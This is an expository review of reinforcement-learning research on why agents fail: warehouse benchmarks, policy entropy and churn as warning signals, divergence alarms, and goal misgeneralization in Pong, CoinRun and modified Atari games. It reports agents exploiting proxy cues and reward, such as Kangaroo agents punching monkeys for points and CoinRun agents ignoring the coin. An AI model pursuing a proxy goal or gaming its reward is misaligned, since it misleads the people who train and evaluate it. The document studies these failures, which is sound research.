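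Khlifi and colleagues doubt that sparse rewards fully explain why the Q-learners (VDN, QMIX and IQL) failed, because earlier studies had found that these algorithms could learn at least something in other tasks with sparse rewards. They counted actions and found that the successful MAA2C and MAPPO agents relied heavily on action 0. They suggest that the Q-learners may not have learned how to exploit this action, possibly because their replay buffers seldom contained it in the states where it was useful.

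### What action 0 does

Khlifi and colleagues state that action 0 means doing nothing in the foraging task, but they don't explain what it means in the warehouse. The documentation of the original warehouse software is inconsistent. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, the guide published with the code, lists four actions, starting with turning left, which would suggest that action 0 is a left turn. But its code example shows five actions for each robot, so one is missing from the list. Papoudakis and colleagues describe the same four actions and print the same example.

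The missing action is almost certainly "do nothing". InstaDeep's reimplementation of the warehouse, *RobotWarehouse Environment*, numbers the actions as do nothing (0), forward (1), turn left (2), turn right (3) and load or unload (4). This is strong evidence but not proof, because Khlifi and colleagues trained their agents with the older software.

If action 0 is doing nothing, the successful robots spent much of their time waiting. They might have waited to avoid getting stuck in the narrow passages. Papoudakis and colleagues note that teams of four need to coordinate to avoid this, while two robots rarely get stuck. A robot might also wait because its teammates are already handling every request. Waiting would help the team deliver more in the first case and merely do no harm in the second, but a count of action 0 cannot distinguish between them.

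Waiting may also be a result of success. A robot that has never learned to fetch a shelf doesn't carry one through a corridor and has no reason to let a loaded teammate pass. Q-learners might therefore use action 0 less because they failed at the task for some other reason. A robot can also stand still without action 0. When two robots try to enter the same cell, the environment moves only one, so a robot can wait its turn by trying to drive forward.

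Another difficulty with the replay buffer hypothesis is that it is less of an alternative to sparse reward than it first appears. A Q-learner that explores at random chooses each of the five actions on 20% of its exploratory steps, so its buffer contains plenty of waiting. But it contains few examples of waiting at useful moments, such as when a loaded robot meets another in a corridor, and few of loading a requested shelf and driving it to the goal. Both are rare because random behaviour seldom gets that far.

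The foraging results also suggest that the Q-learners have more difficulty as reward becomes rarer, and that no single action plays a special role. All three Q-learning algorithms scored at least 0.96 on the 8 × 8 grids, but between 0.09 and 0.17 on 15x15-3p-5f. The actions are the same at both grid sizes, but agents are less likely to come across food together on the larger grid, so reward is rarer there.

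Replay may still have made matters worse. The buffers in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues held 5,000 episodes or a million steps, whichever took less memory. Warehouse episodes lasted 500 steps, so the limit there was a million steps. A Q-learner that happened to deliver a shelf during early exploration would therefore lose that example a million steps later, and its buffer would fill with the unsuccessful behaviour that followed.

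But COMA, which has no replay buffer, also failed in that benchmark. It is an on-policy policy-gradient method whose critic learns action values, while the critics of MAA2C and MAPPO learn only state values. COMA never averaged more than 1.48 deliveries, whether or not its agents shared a network. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that action values are hard to learn when rewards are so rare, which would explain the failures of both COMA and the Q-learners.

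The comparison was also uneven. Papoudakis and colleagues trained the on-policy algorithms for 40 million steps in the warehouse and the off-policy algorithms for only 4 million. They consider this fair because off-policy algorithms can use the same experience many times. That is reasonable when the experience contains something to learn from, but replaying a run without a delivery does not produce one, and the on-policy algorithms had ten times as many steps in which to make a delivery.

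### Off-policy algorithms that did learn

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed this imbalance by giving every algorithm 40 million steps in the warehouse. They also tested newer algorithms, including QPLEX and CDS. Like QMIX, QPLEX is a value-decomposition method, but it can represent a wider range of relationships between the agents' values and the team's value. CDS builds on QPLEX and rewards agents for behaving differently from one another, while still letting them share useful experience. Both are off-policy and learn from replay.

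The tasks were "hard" variants of the warehouse, in which half as many shelves are requested at any time as there are robots, instead of one per robot. The table gives the mean number of deliveries over five seeds with a 75% confidence interval.

| Algorithm | Learns from replay | Tiny, 2 robots, hard | Tiny, 4 robots, hard | Small, 4 robots, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | yes | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
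| QPLEX | yes | 0.61 ± 0.45 | 11.73 ± 10.81 | 0.94 ± 0.63 |
| CDS | yes | 4.00 ± 2.30 | 27.37 ± 6.88 | 4.11 ± 0.32 |
| COMA | no | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| MAA2C | no | 2.25 ± 0.62 | 6.87 ± 7.12 | 1.38 ± 1.26 |
| MAPPO | no | 2.91 ± 0.82 | 17.10 ± 5.31 | 4.14 ± 2.12 |

With four robots in the tiny warehouse, CDS had a higher average than MAPPO, although their confidence intervals overlapped. QPLEX also learned in at least some runs. Its interval runs from about 1 delivery to more than 22, which suggests that some seeds did well and others hardly learned. CDS and QPLEX faced the same sparse reward as QMIX and also learned from replay, so neither sparse reward nor replay is enough on its own to prevent learning. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that this result conflicts with the view that value decomposition needs dense rewards. COMA, which has no replay buffer, failed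 again.

Results for two other algorithms give mixed support to the idea that QMIX's restricted way of combining values is the problem. MASER, which adds subgoals to QMIX, averaged at most 0.02 deliveries in any of the three tasks, as one would expect if the idea were right. But EMC, which adds a curiosity bonus to QPLEX, made 1.66 deliveries with two robots in the tiny warehouse and none with four, so building on QPLEX evidently does not guarantee success.

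Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran QMIX with their software's default settings, but ran QPLEX and CDS with settings those algorithms' designers had recommended for difficult tasks. They argue that tuning made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Their software can also make off-policy algorithms replay some experiences more often than others (prioritised replay). If the benchmark runs used this, ordinary replay could still be a bigger obstacle than these results suggest.

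The new benchmark doesn't test the suggestion about action 0 directly, because it compares returns and training times, not action counts. QPLEX and CDS may have learned to wait at the right moments despite using replay, so waiting could still be important. The hard variants may also change how useful waiting is. With four robots and only two requests, two robots at a time have no requested shelf to fetch, so a successful team might wait more than in the standard warehouse because it has less to do.

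A student project offers weak evidence that QMIX needs more exploration. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025) found that QMIX learned nothing in the warehouse with default settings, which reduce random exploration over the first 50,000 steps. When they extended this period to 5 million steps, QMIX averaged 3.25 deliveries with two robots in the tiny warehouse.

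Their measurements of random behaviour suggest why this might help. Robots that acted at random made 0.05 deliveries per episode, or one every 10,000 steps. At that rate, 50,000 steps of random exploration would produce about five deliveries, and 5 million steps about 500. Papoudakis and colleagues had tried only 50,000 and 200,000 steps for this setting.

However, Allman and colleagues also increased the replay buffer from 5,000 to 200,000, the batch size from 32 to 256 and the training time from 2 million to 20 million steps. Any of these changes could have made the difference. Their independent PPO agents made at most 0.38 deliveries, while those of Papoudakis and colleagues made about 20 in the tiny warehouse with two robots, so Allman and colleagues' comparison between algorithms is doubtful too. They describe their work as a course project, not formal research.

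### Experiments that would settle the warehouse question

The simplest test of whether waiting matters is to train MAPPO in the standard warehouse without action 0, the action for waiting. With all five actions, MAPPO made about 49 deliveries with four robots in the tiny warehouse. If it made 30 without action 0, waiting would be useful, but a lack of waiting would not explain why Q-learners made fewer than one delivery. It could explain their failure only if MAPPO's deliveries also fell almost to zero.

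Blocking action 0 in agents that had already finished training would be quicker, since it requires no new training, but the result would be harder to interpret. The agents would end up in situations they had never met, so a drop in deliveries could mean that waiting was essential or only that these agents had come to depend on it.

To test the role of replay, experimenters could add recordings of successful MAPPO agents to QMIX's buffer. These recordings would contain well-timed waiting but also many deliveries, so either could explain an improvement. A second group of QMIX agents should therefore receive recordings with the same number of deliveries from MAPPO agents trained without action 0, provided that those agents had learned to deliver. If both groups improved equally, QMIX had lacked examples of success, as the sparse-reward hypothesis implies. If only the group that saw waiting improved,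 Khlifi and colleagues would be right that waiting was what QMIX lacked. If neither improved, the problem would probably lie in how QMIX learns from its experience rather than in what that experience contains.

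## Can changes during training warn of failure before the reward does?

Khlifi and colleagues used their measurements to compare algorithms after training. The measurements would be more valuable if they could show during training that an agent was about to fail. Khlifi and colleagues cite an early argument that this is possible. *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence* (Abdallah, 2009) describes a team whose performance looked settled while its members' policies were still changing, and later got worse.

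### Steady performance, changing policies

Abdallah simulated 100 agents on a 10 × 10 grid, each with its own queue of tasks. New tasks arrived only at the 16 agents in the centre. An agent could carry out a task itself or pass it to a neighbour, which then had the same choice. Agents couldn't see one another's queues and learned only from how long each task took to complete. The goal was to keep the average completion time short.

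Two learning algorithms, WPL and GIGA-WoLF, adjusted the probability of each choice. In a run of 200,000 steps, completion time settled quickly under WPL and after about 75,000 steps under GIGA-WoLF. The average policy entropy of the GIGA-WoLF agents was still falling at the end of the run, although most researchers would have concluded from the completion times that both teams had converged. Abdallah therefore repeated the simulation with 600,000 steps. After 250,000 steps, completion times under GIGA-WoLF slowly began to lengthen, while entropy continued to fall. Both measures remained stable under WPL.

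Abdallah does not establish what caused the decline, but long queues are one possibility. The agents do best when they spread tasks over several neighbours, and falling entropy means that each agent relies increasingly on one neighbour.

Entropy revealed the instability in this case, but a policy's most probable action can change while its entropy stays the same. The fall in entropy proves that the GIGA-WoLF policies were changing, but the WPL policies may also have been changing while their entropy held steady. This single decline under one algorithm shows that steady performance can precede a fall, but not how often it does.

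Later work supports the distinction between stable reward and stable policies. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls average reward a weaker measure of convergence than the policies. It also reports that the size of the gradients that drive each update gave no clear indication of convergence.

*Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) defines convergence using only the policy. An agent has converged if, throughout the last 20% of a run, the probability of each action stays within 0.05 of its value at the start of that period. According to the same paper, a high rate of convergence isn't necessarily better than a low one. An agent can converge on a bad policy, and a slow drift like the one in Abdallah's simulation could count as convergence if the run ended early enough.

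### A policy that locked on to one action

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) claim that signals from inside the learning process reveal failures well before reward does. They trained agents in simulated computer networks of 12, 22, 100 and 500 nodes. Each agent saw only part of the network and earned rewards for gaining control of nodes.

Their framework has two levels. At the upper level, they compare exploration schedules, as well as behaviour before and after the agent controls half of the network. At the lower level, they use action values, prediction errors and replay priorities to track how the agent's preferences form. They trained most agents with deep Q-learning and used PPO to see whether the same patterns appeared in an agent that learns its policy directly.

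Their clearest example of failure is a PPO agent in the 500-node network. They tracked its policy entropy and its confidence, which they define as the gap between its two highest action scores. With a gap of 3, the top action is about 20 times as probable as the second.

In episodes 1 to 18, entropy was high, the gap was close to zero, and the dominant action (the one with the highest average probability in an episode) kept changing. Between episodes 19 and about 26, entropy dropped almost to zero and the gap rose abruptly. One action was dominant from episode 18 to 27. Another replaced it in episode 28 and remained dominant until training ended at episode 50.

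Goel and colleagues report that entropy began to collapse while reward was still improving. Reward then became unstable and fell, and it didn't recover. They don't say in which episode reward began to fall, so it is unclear how much warning a developer would have had.

They describe the policy's collapse as the cause of the reward's collapse. The order of events is compatible with this, but a third factor, such as one bad update, could have caused both. Experimenters could test this by increasing the exploration bonus as soon as entropy began to drop, then comparing those runs with otherwise identical runs left unchanged. If reward collapsed only in the unchanged runs, the loss of entropy would probably be a cause.

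The three signals are also not independent evidence. Entropy, confidence and the dominant action all come from the same action scores, and a large enough gap between the top two scores forces entropy down. The early changes of dominant action are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when the leading scores are nearly equal, a tiny shift can put a different action first.

Goel and colleagues don't state how many runs or seeds they used for this result, or for their findings on prediction errors and replay. The shaded bands in their comparison of algorithms show variation across training steps, not between runs. This is a serious gap, because identical training can have very different outcomes. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes agents that learn with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond. Five of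 eight runs with identical code collapsed, even as the model's predictions kept improving on the usual check. One seed led to collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. A correlation found in a single run did not hold in others.

### Convergence or collapse?

Entropy also falls when learning succeeds. Three corridor robots could have identical entropy curves, starting at 0.69 nats when they choose at random and ending at zero, but learn different behaviour. The first learns to wait only when its sensor reports a cart, and earns an average of 5.9. The second learns to always drive on and earns 5.3. The third learns to always wait and earns nothing.

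The dominant action distinguishes only the third robot from the others. The first robot drives forward on more than 99% of its steps, so it looks as fixed on one action as the second, even though its policy is the best possible. An engineer would have to show both robots a cart to discover that only the first responds to it.

A policy has converged when it stops changing, whether it is good or bad. It has collapsed when it has lost variety it needed, so that it performs badly and explores too little to recover. Goel and colleagues recognise the difference, but define collapse as an "excessive" concentration of probability without saying how much is excessive.

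Goel and colleagues interpret similar changes during training as success in one case and failure in another. In one comparison, a policy's action scores ranged from about −0.75 to 0.5 in episode 10 and from about −7 to 7.5 in episode 25, which they interpret as convergence on an effective strategy. In the 500-node network, a similar concentration of preferences appeared at about the same stage of training, and they interpret it as collapse. When they compare PPO with Q-learning, they treat the PPO agent's preference for one action in this network as a sign of useful learning, but when they discuss the collapse, they describe the same action as the one on which the agent became stuck.

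A developer watching the entropy curve at episode 25 would not know which reading was right. They could eventually tell from the reward curve, but then entropy would not have provided the warning. Language-model agents present the same difficulty because, according to *RAGEN* (2025), their entropy should decline steadily when they learn well.

### Prediction errors and prioritised replay

The prediction error, or temporal-difference error (δ), is the difference between a Q-learner's old estimate and the better-informed estimate that an update moves it towards. When the corridor robot makes its first delivery, the error in cell 6 is 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, it is 5 at the second delivery and 2.5 at the third. Errors shrink as the agent learns to predict its rewards, and they grow again if the environment changes.

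Goel and colleagues tested this by changing the 12-node network while a Q-learning agent was training. In an unchanged network, the average error fell from 0.013 to about 0.001 and later rose to between 0.002 and 0.003. In a second condition, they disabled the agent's preferred action at two points in training. The error rose about sevenfold the first time and less the second time, while reward dipped briefly and recovered. In a third condition, nodes the agent controlled kept resetting at random. The error stayed between 0.003 and 0.006, and reward was only 60–70% of its normal level.

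This is better evidence than the PPO collapse, because the experimenters caused the change and knew when it happened. It shows that prediction errors can reveal disruption that barely affects reward. But as a warning of failure, the sevenfold spike would have been a false alarm, because the agent soon found other actions that worked almost as well. The agent subjected to random resets lost far more reward and did not recover, but it showed no such spike, so an alarm that responded only to sharp spikes might have missed its failure.

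Prediction errors also determine what an agent learns from in prioritised replay. Ordinary replay samples past experiences with equal probability, while prioritised replay favours those with large errors. The probability of sampling experience i is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon_0$$

where ε₀ is a small constant that gives every experience some chance and α controls the strength of the preference. This α is not the learning rate. Goel and colleagues set it to 0.6, so an experience with ten times the priority of another was about four times as likely to be replayed. A correction during learning partly offsets this bias.

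Prioritised replay, which is meant to speed up learning, made learning less stable and lowered the final reward in the 100-node and 500-node networks. Prediction errors also stayed high for longer than with ordinary replay. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent kept replaying surprising experiences that had stopped being useful. Papadopoulos and colleagues' software also offers prioritised replay, but this result suggests it would not necessarily have helped their Q-learners in the warehouse.

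The explanation is plausible, but the errors don't prove it. Prioritised replay deliberately selects experiences with large errors, so if Goel and colleagues averaged the errors over replayed experiences, the average would be higher even for an agent that predicted its rewards equally well. They also rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but that would require trying several values of α, and they report only one. The reward curves already showed that prioritised replay was doing worse, so the prediction errors suggested a reason for the problem but didn't give early warning of it.

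### How much change is normal?

A warning based on changes in a policy requires knowing how much a healthy policy changes. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that the answer is far more than most researchers expect. They measured the probability that an update moves from some actions to others in a state s:

$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a\mid s) - \pi'(a\mid s)\right|$$

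For a Q-learner that always takes the highest-valued action, W is 1 in a state where that action changes and 0 where it doesn't, so the average of W is the share of states where the action changed. Unlike KL divergence, W can't become infinite.

Schaul and colleagues trained two kinds of Q-learning agent, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games, with three seeds per game. On average, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. If each update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preference roughly a million times per state. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

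One update can have such a wide effect because the network uses the same weights for every state. In the corridor, a table of action values would let the robot update its estimates for cell 6 without changing those for cell 2, but a network can't keep them separate. Suppose that partway through training its estimates in cell 2 are 6.55 for driving on and 6.50 for waiting. If an update for cell 6 happens to lower the first by 0.04 and raise the second by 0.03, the robot will prefer to wait in cell 2, although it has learned nothing new about that cell.

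Experiments by Schaul and colleagues support this account. Churn continued when they fixed the agent's training data, and when they replaced its moving learning targets with the returns it had received. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. A learning rule that widens the gaps between action values also reduced it. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn requires both a network whose updates affect all states and a noisy learning process.

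Much of this change makes no difference to performance. In the game Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had levelled off. Many states have several equally good actions, or actions with no effect, so a policy can keep changing without getting better or worse. In Abdallah's result, the GIGA-WoLF policies also kept changing, but performance later fell. A developer therefore cannot tell from continued change alone whether performance will fall.

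Churn can be useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions. DoubleDQN learned well on many games after the experimenters removed its random exploration. When they also made it choose actions using an older copy of its network, updated only every 120,000 frames, its performance collapsed in most games. In further tests, updating that copy about every 1,000 learning steps preserved most of the benefit, so the agents needed much less churn than they had.

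Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied how churn can harm training. In agents with both a policy network and a critic, unintended changes in the estimated values distort the next policy update, and unintended changes in the policy distort the next value update. These errors can compound. PPO agents also show churn. PPO's clipping considers only the states in the current batch, so the policy can change by more than the clipping ratio in other states. Measuring MAPPO's divergence only on its training batches could therefore understate how much its policy changes.

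Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changing a network's outputs on a separate batch of states. The penalty reduced churn and improved returns in most of their tests. With PPO networks four times the usual width, it raised a simulated four-legged robot's average return over six seeds from 3,014 to 4,917. The penalty reduces churn without eliminating it, so this result is consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration.

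### Putting a warning to the test

A useful warning needs a threshold chosen in advance, a count of how often it is wrong, and a test on runs that weren't used to choose the threshold. Goel and colleagues provide none of these, so their results suggest a possible warning sign but don't show that it predicts failure. Even if 20 healthy runs produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

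Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, ran such a test for a different kind of failure. They trained simulated walking robots with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm whose critic estimates action values. With very wide networks and four updates per time step, these estimates sometimes grow out of control, or diverge. A program stopped any run once the critic's error or its estimates passed a fixed limit.

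The warning sign was how fast the logarithm of the average estimate rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000. Bu and colleagues fixed this period after the first 32 runs with a two-legged robot, before collecting the rest of the data. They then used some runs to choose an alarm threshold and applied it to others. The table shows the results for runs of up to 80,000 steps.

| Robot | Runs | Diverged | Caught at step 15,000 | Missed | False alarms |
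|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged (Walker2d) | 64 | 31 | 22 | 9 | 6 of 33 healthy runs (18%) |
| Four-legged (Ant) | 32 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 of 21 healthy runs (5%) |

The alarm also worked on 21 new seeds of the two-legged robot, each run with and without it. Using it to stop runs early saved about a quarter of the training steps that perfect foresight would have saved. A rule that stopped runs with low returns at step 15,000 saved less than a quarter as many steps as the alarm in the original two-legged runs, and wasted steps in the four-legged ones. An internal measurement can predict at least one kind of failure better than reward does, and this one requires little extra computation because the algorithm already computes the estimates.

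Bu and colleagues also counted dormant units, parts of the network that hardly respond to any input. Other researchers treat these as a symptom of failing networks, but the count predicted divergence no better than chance. In another simulated robot, the return still rose even though more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant.

The alarm also doesn't work for every algorithm or every definition of failure. With TD3, a related algorithm, growth in the estimates predicted nothing and the alarm wasted steps. For the two-legged robot, early growth was almost unrelated to the best return a run achieved, so the alarm predicts that the critic will diverge, not that the robot will walk badly. Some false alarms may have been correct but early, since the estimates were still rising in 30 of the 33 runs that hadn't diverged by step 80,000.

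False alarms matter more when failure is rare. Nearly half of the two-legged runs diverged, and 22 of the 28 alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs had diverged and the alarm had kept the same error rates, about five in six alarms would have been false. The closest comparable test of falling entropy involves language-model agents. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a fixed rule that caught all three collapses in runs held back for testing, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. However, the rule required two other signals as well as a fall in entropy.

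## What can identical measurements hide?

An alarm based on simple measurements works only if those measurements differ between faulty and healthy agents. But two agents can have the same entropy, update divergence and action frequencies while doing opposite things. Agents can also behave identically throughout training and then behave differently when something in their environment changes.

### Opposite behaviour, equal counts

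Suppose a cart stands in the corridor robot's doorway at random on half of all time steps. The safe robot moves when the doorway is clear and waits when a cart is there. The backwards robot waits when the doorway is clear and drives into carts. Each robot has an even chance of moving at each step, so on average it waits once and moves once per run. The table compares their behaviour at the doorway after training.

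| | Safe robot | Backwards robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent moving | 50% | 50% |
| Steps spent waiting | 50% | 50% |
| Policy entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Update divergence | 0 | 0 |
| Moves when the doorway is clear | always | never |
| Moves when a cart is there | never | always |

Entropy is zero because neither robot ever hesitates, and divergence is zero because neither policy is still changing. The counts match because an action's frequency is an average over observations:

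$$f(a) = \sum_o d(o)\,\pi(a\mid o)$$

Here d(o) is the share of steps on which the agent observes o. Many policies have the same average. For example, with ten equally common observations and two actions, 252 deterministic policies take each action half the time. Khlifi and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour depends on what an agent observes as well as on its policy, but their Task Switching measure records only the actions.

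Combining the measurements doesn't distinguish the two robots. For both, the entropy of the overall counts is 0.69 nats and the policy entropy is zero, so the difference is 0.69 nats. This difference is the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how strongly a robot's actions depend on the situation. It is the same whether the robot responds to carts by stopping or by speeding up.

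The return would distinguish these two robots, since one delivers every parcel and the other crashes every time. But two robots can also earn the same return while behaving differently. Suppose both can choose between two equally long routes, one of which passes people's desks. The first robot takes that route at night and the second takes it during the day. They earn the same return and use each route equally often, but only the second gets in people's way.

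*Position* (2026) defines a metric M as failing to identify a property φ if there are two policies, π_A and π_B, with M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B). As a remedy, it proposes a behavioural test, a function of the agent's recorded runs whose value differs whenever φ differs.

### Counting each situation separately

An analyst can easily construct such a test for the robots at the doorway by counting moves and waits separately for clear and blocked doorways, as in the last two rows of the table. In the warehouse, the analyst could count action 0 separately for robots that meet a loaded teammate in a corridor, to see whether they wait at useful moments.

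Separate counts provide no information about situations that never arise, and little about those that rarely do. They also require the analyst to choose which situations to separate. Suppose a robot waits for carts in daylight but not in the dark, and half of the carts come in the dark. An analyst who separates only clear from blocked doorways will find that the robot waits for 50% of carts, as it would if it chose at random with equal odds. If its policy entropy is zero, the analyst can infer that the robot is responding to something else in its observations, but not what.

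Treating every situation separately is not practical either. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 situations, but 100 runs of the original corridor produce only about 600 observations. Most situations would have one observation or none, so the analyst would have to group them again and decide which differences to ignore.

### Cues that always agree

We can't always tell two agents apart, even with complete counts of their actions in every situation. Suppose the doorway also has a warning light that comes on whenever a cart is there. One robot uses only its sensor to decide when to wait, and another uses only the light. As long as the light works, both robots take the same action in every situation, so any statistic of their behaviour will be identical. If the bulb fails, the robot that relies on the light will hit the next cart.

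Training never includes a cart without the light or the light without a cart. A deterministic policy could move or wait in each case, so four policies fit the same training behaviour. With three cues that always agree, 64 policies fit, and with four cues, 16,384 do.

The behavioural test in *Position* therefore can't tell the two robots apart if its recordings come only from the training environment, because both robots would produce the same recordings. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a similar general result, that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. The robots' networks do differ, and an engineer could query them with a mismatched sensor and light, but that would be an intervention rather than a measurement of training behaviour.

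### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents with high scores were largely ignoring the ball (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

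The experimenters had built agents whose decisions a person can read. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations such as distance and speed, and uses these to choose an action. They trained a small network with PPO for 20 million frames, then converted it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Over three seeds, these agents averaged 17.2 points, while ordinary agents that learned from the screen image averaged 16.4.

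The experimenters found that the tree's decision at one moment of play depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The experimenters let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

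To test this reading, the experimenters made the opponent invisible but let it go on playing. Agents of both kinds fell to the level of random play. This result alone cannot rule out that they failed because the picture no longer resembled anything they had seen in training. The game was still playable, since agents trained without information about the opponent did well whether or not it was visible.

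A better test keeps the opponent on the screen but makes its position uninformative. In the modified game LazyEnemy, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the ball comes back towards it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that image-based PPO agents scored 18 in the ordinary game and −15 in LazyEnemy, while DQN, a Q-learning agent, fell from 19 to −15.

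The tree suggested the fault, and the modified games confirmed it. For the image-based agents, which had no tree, the only evidence came from the modified games. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, so they gave no hint of a problem.

The two cues in Pong agreed almost perfectly. Someone who studied the few frames in which the paddle lagged behind the ball might have found the fault in ordinary play, but only if they already suspected the paddle. According to Delfosse and colleagues, nobody had reported this fault before, although Pong is one of the field's most familiar games.

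### The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained PPO agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

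When the coin was moved to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had required the same actions.

Even in the altered levels, a simple success rate can mislead, because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding hazards better. When it missed the coin, it kept going right instead of turning back.

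Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall rather than just going right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic, however, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together.

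In this case, changing the environment exposed the fault without an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The experimenters also produced importance maps for the critic, but these could not rule out that the coin mattered too. Entropy and action counts might not have revealed the fault even in the altered levels, because the agent still ran right confidently.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent is lost or competently pursuing the wrong goal. They calculate how probable a recorded path would be for an agent pursuing some goal, and for a device that merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, they simulated a policy that went to the goal's old location and one that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The method gave a 99.99% probability that the path to the old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 7% for the wandering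 path. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Changing the training levels largely fixed the problem in CoinRun, where goal misgeneralization fell sharply when only 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using location as its cue.

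### Later tests in simplified games

Blüml and colleagues extended the Pong test to other Atari games. They altered values in the simulated console's memory to produce more than 200 modified games, most intended to be no harder than the originals. They tested six types of image-based agent on 32 modifications of 17 games, without further training. The table shows some of the scores for PPO and for IMPALA, another method that trains a policy with a critic.

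| Game | Change | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing | The agent's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | All blocks are red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

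PPO and IMPALA earned similar scores in the ordinary version of Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road. With the cars stopped, IMPALA crossed as often as before but PPO mostly failed, a difference that could not have been predicted from their ordinary scores.

To check that the changes did not make the games harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people to play 15 games and one modification of each. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the modified version for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15 modifications. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Since everyone played the modified version last, practice may explain some of the human improvement, but it can't explain why the agents got worse.

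Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, meaning cues that work in training for the wrong reasons. Their results show that the agents are brittle, but a lower score doesn't reveal which cue was responsible. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents learn to punch monkeys instead because it earns more points. An agent that scores nothing after the monkeys disappear has lost its source of points. Its fault comes from the reward, whereas the Pong agent pursued the right outcome but relied on the wrong object.

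Giving an agent a list of objects instead of an image protects it from changes in colour, but much less from changes in how the game works. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that this happens in Pong because the paddle and the ball remain correlated however the program represents them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that masking everything except the objects can reduce reliance on the shortcut. But the opponent's paddle is an object, so this masking doesn't remove the misleading cue.

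*JAXtari* (2026), a faster reimplementation of the Atari games, produced the same general result. PPO agents trained on the original games systematically performed worse in modified versions, including simplified ones. An agent can complete 100 million training steps from images in under an hour on a single graphics card, so these tests no longer need much computing time.

### Predicting which cue an agent will follow

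If researchers could predict which of several cues an agent will learn, they would know what to test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. The object's colour and shape never varied during a stage of training, so nothing in the task determined whether the agent should pursue the colour or the shape. Some agents then had a second stage with a different object.

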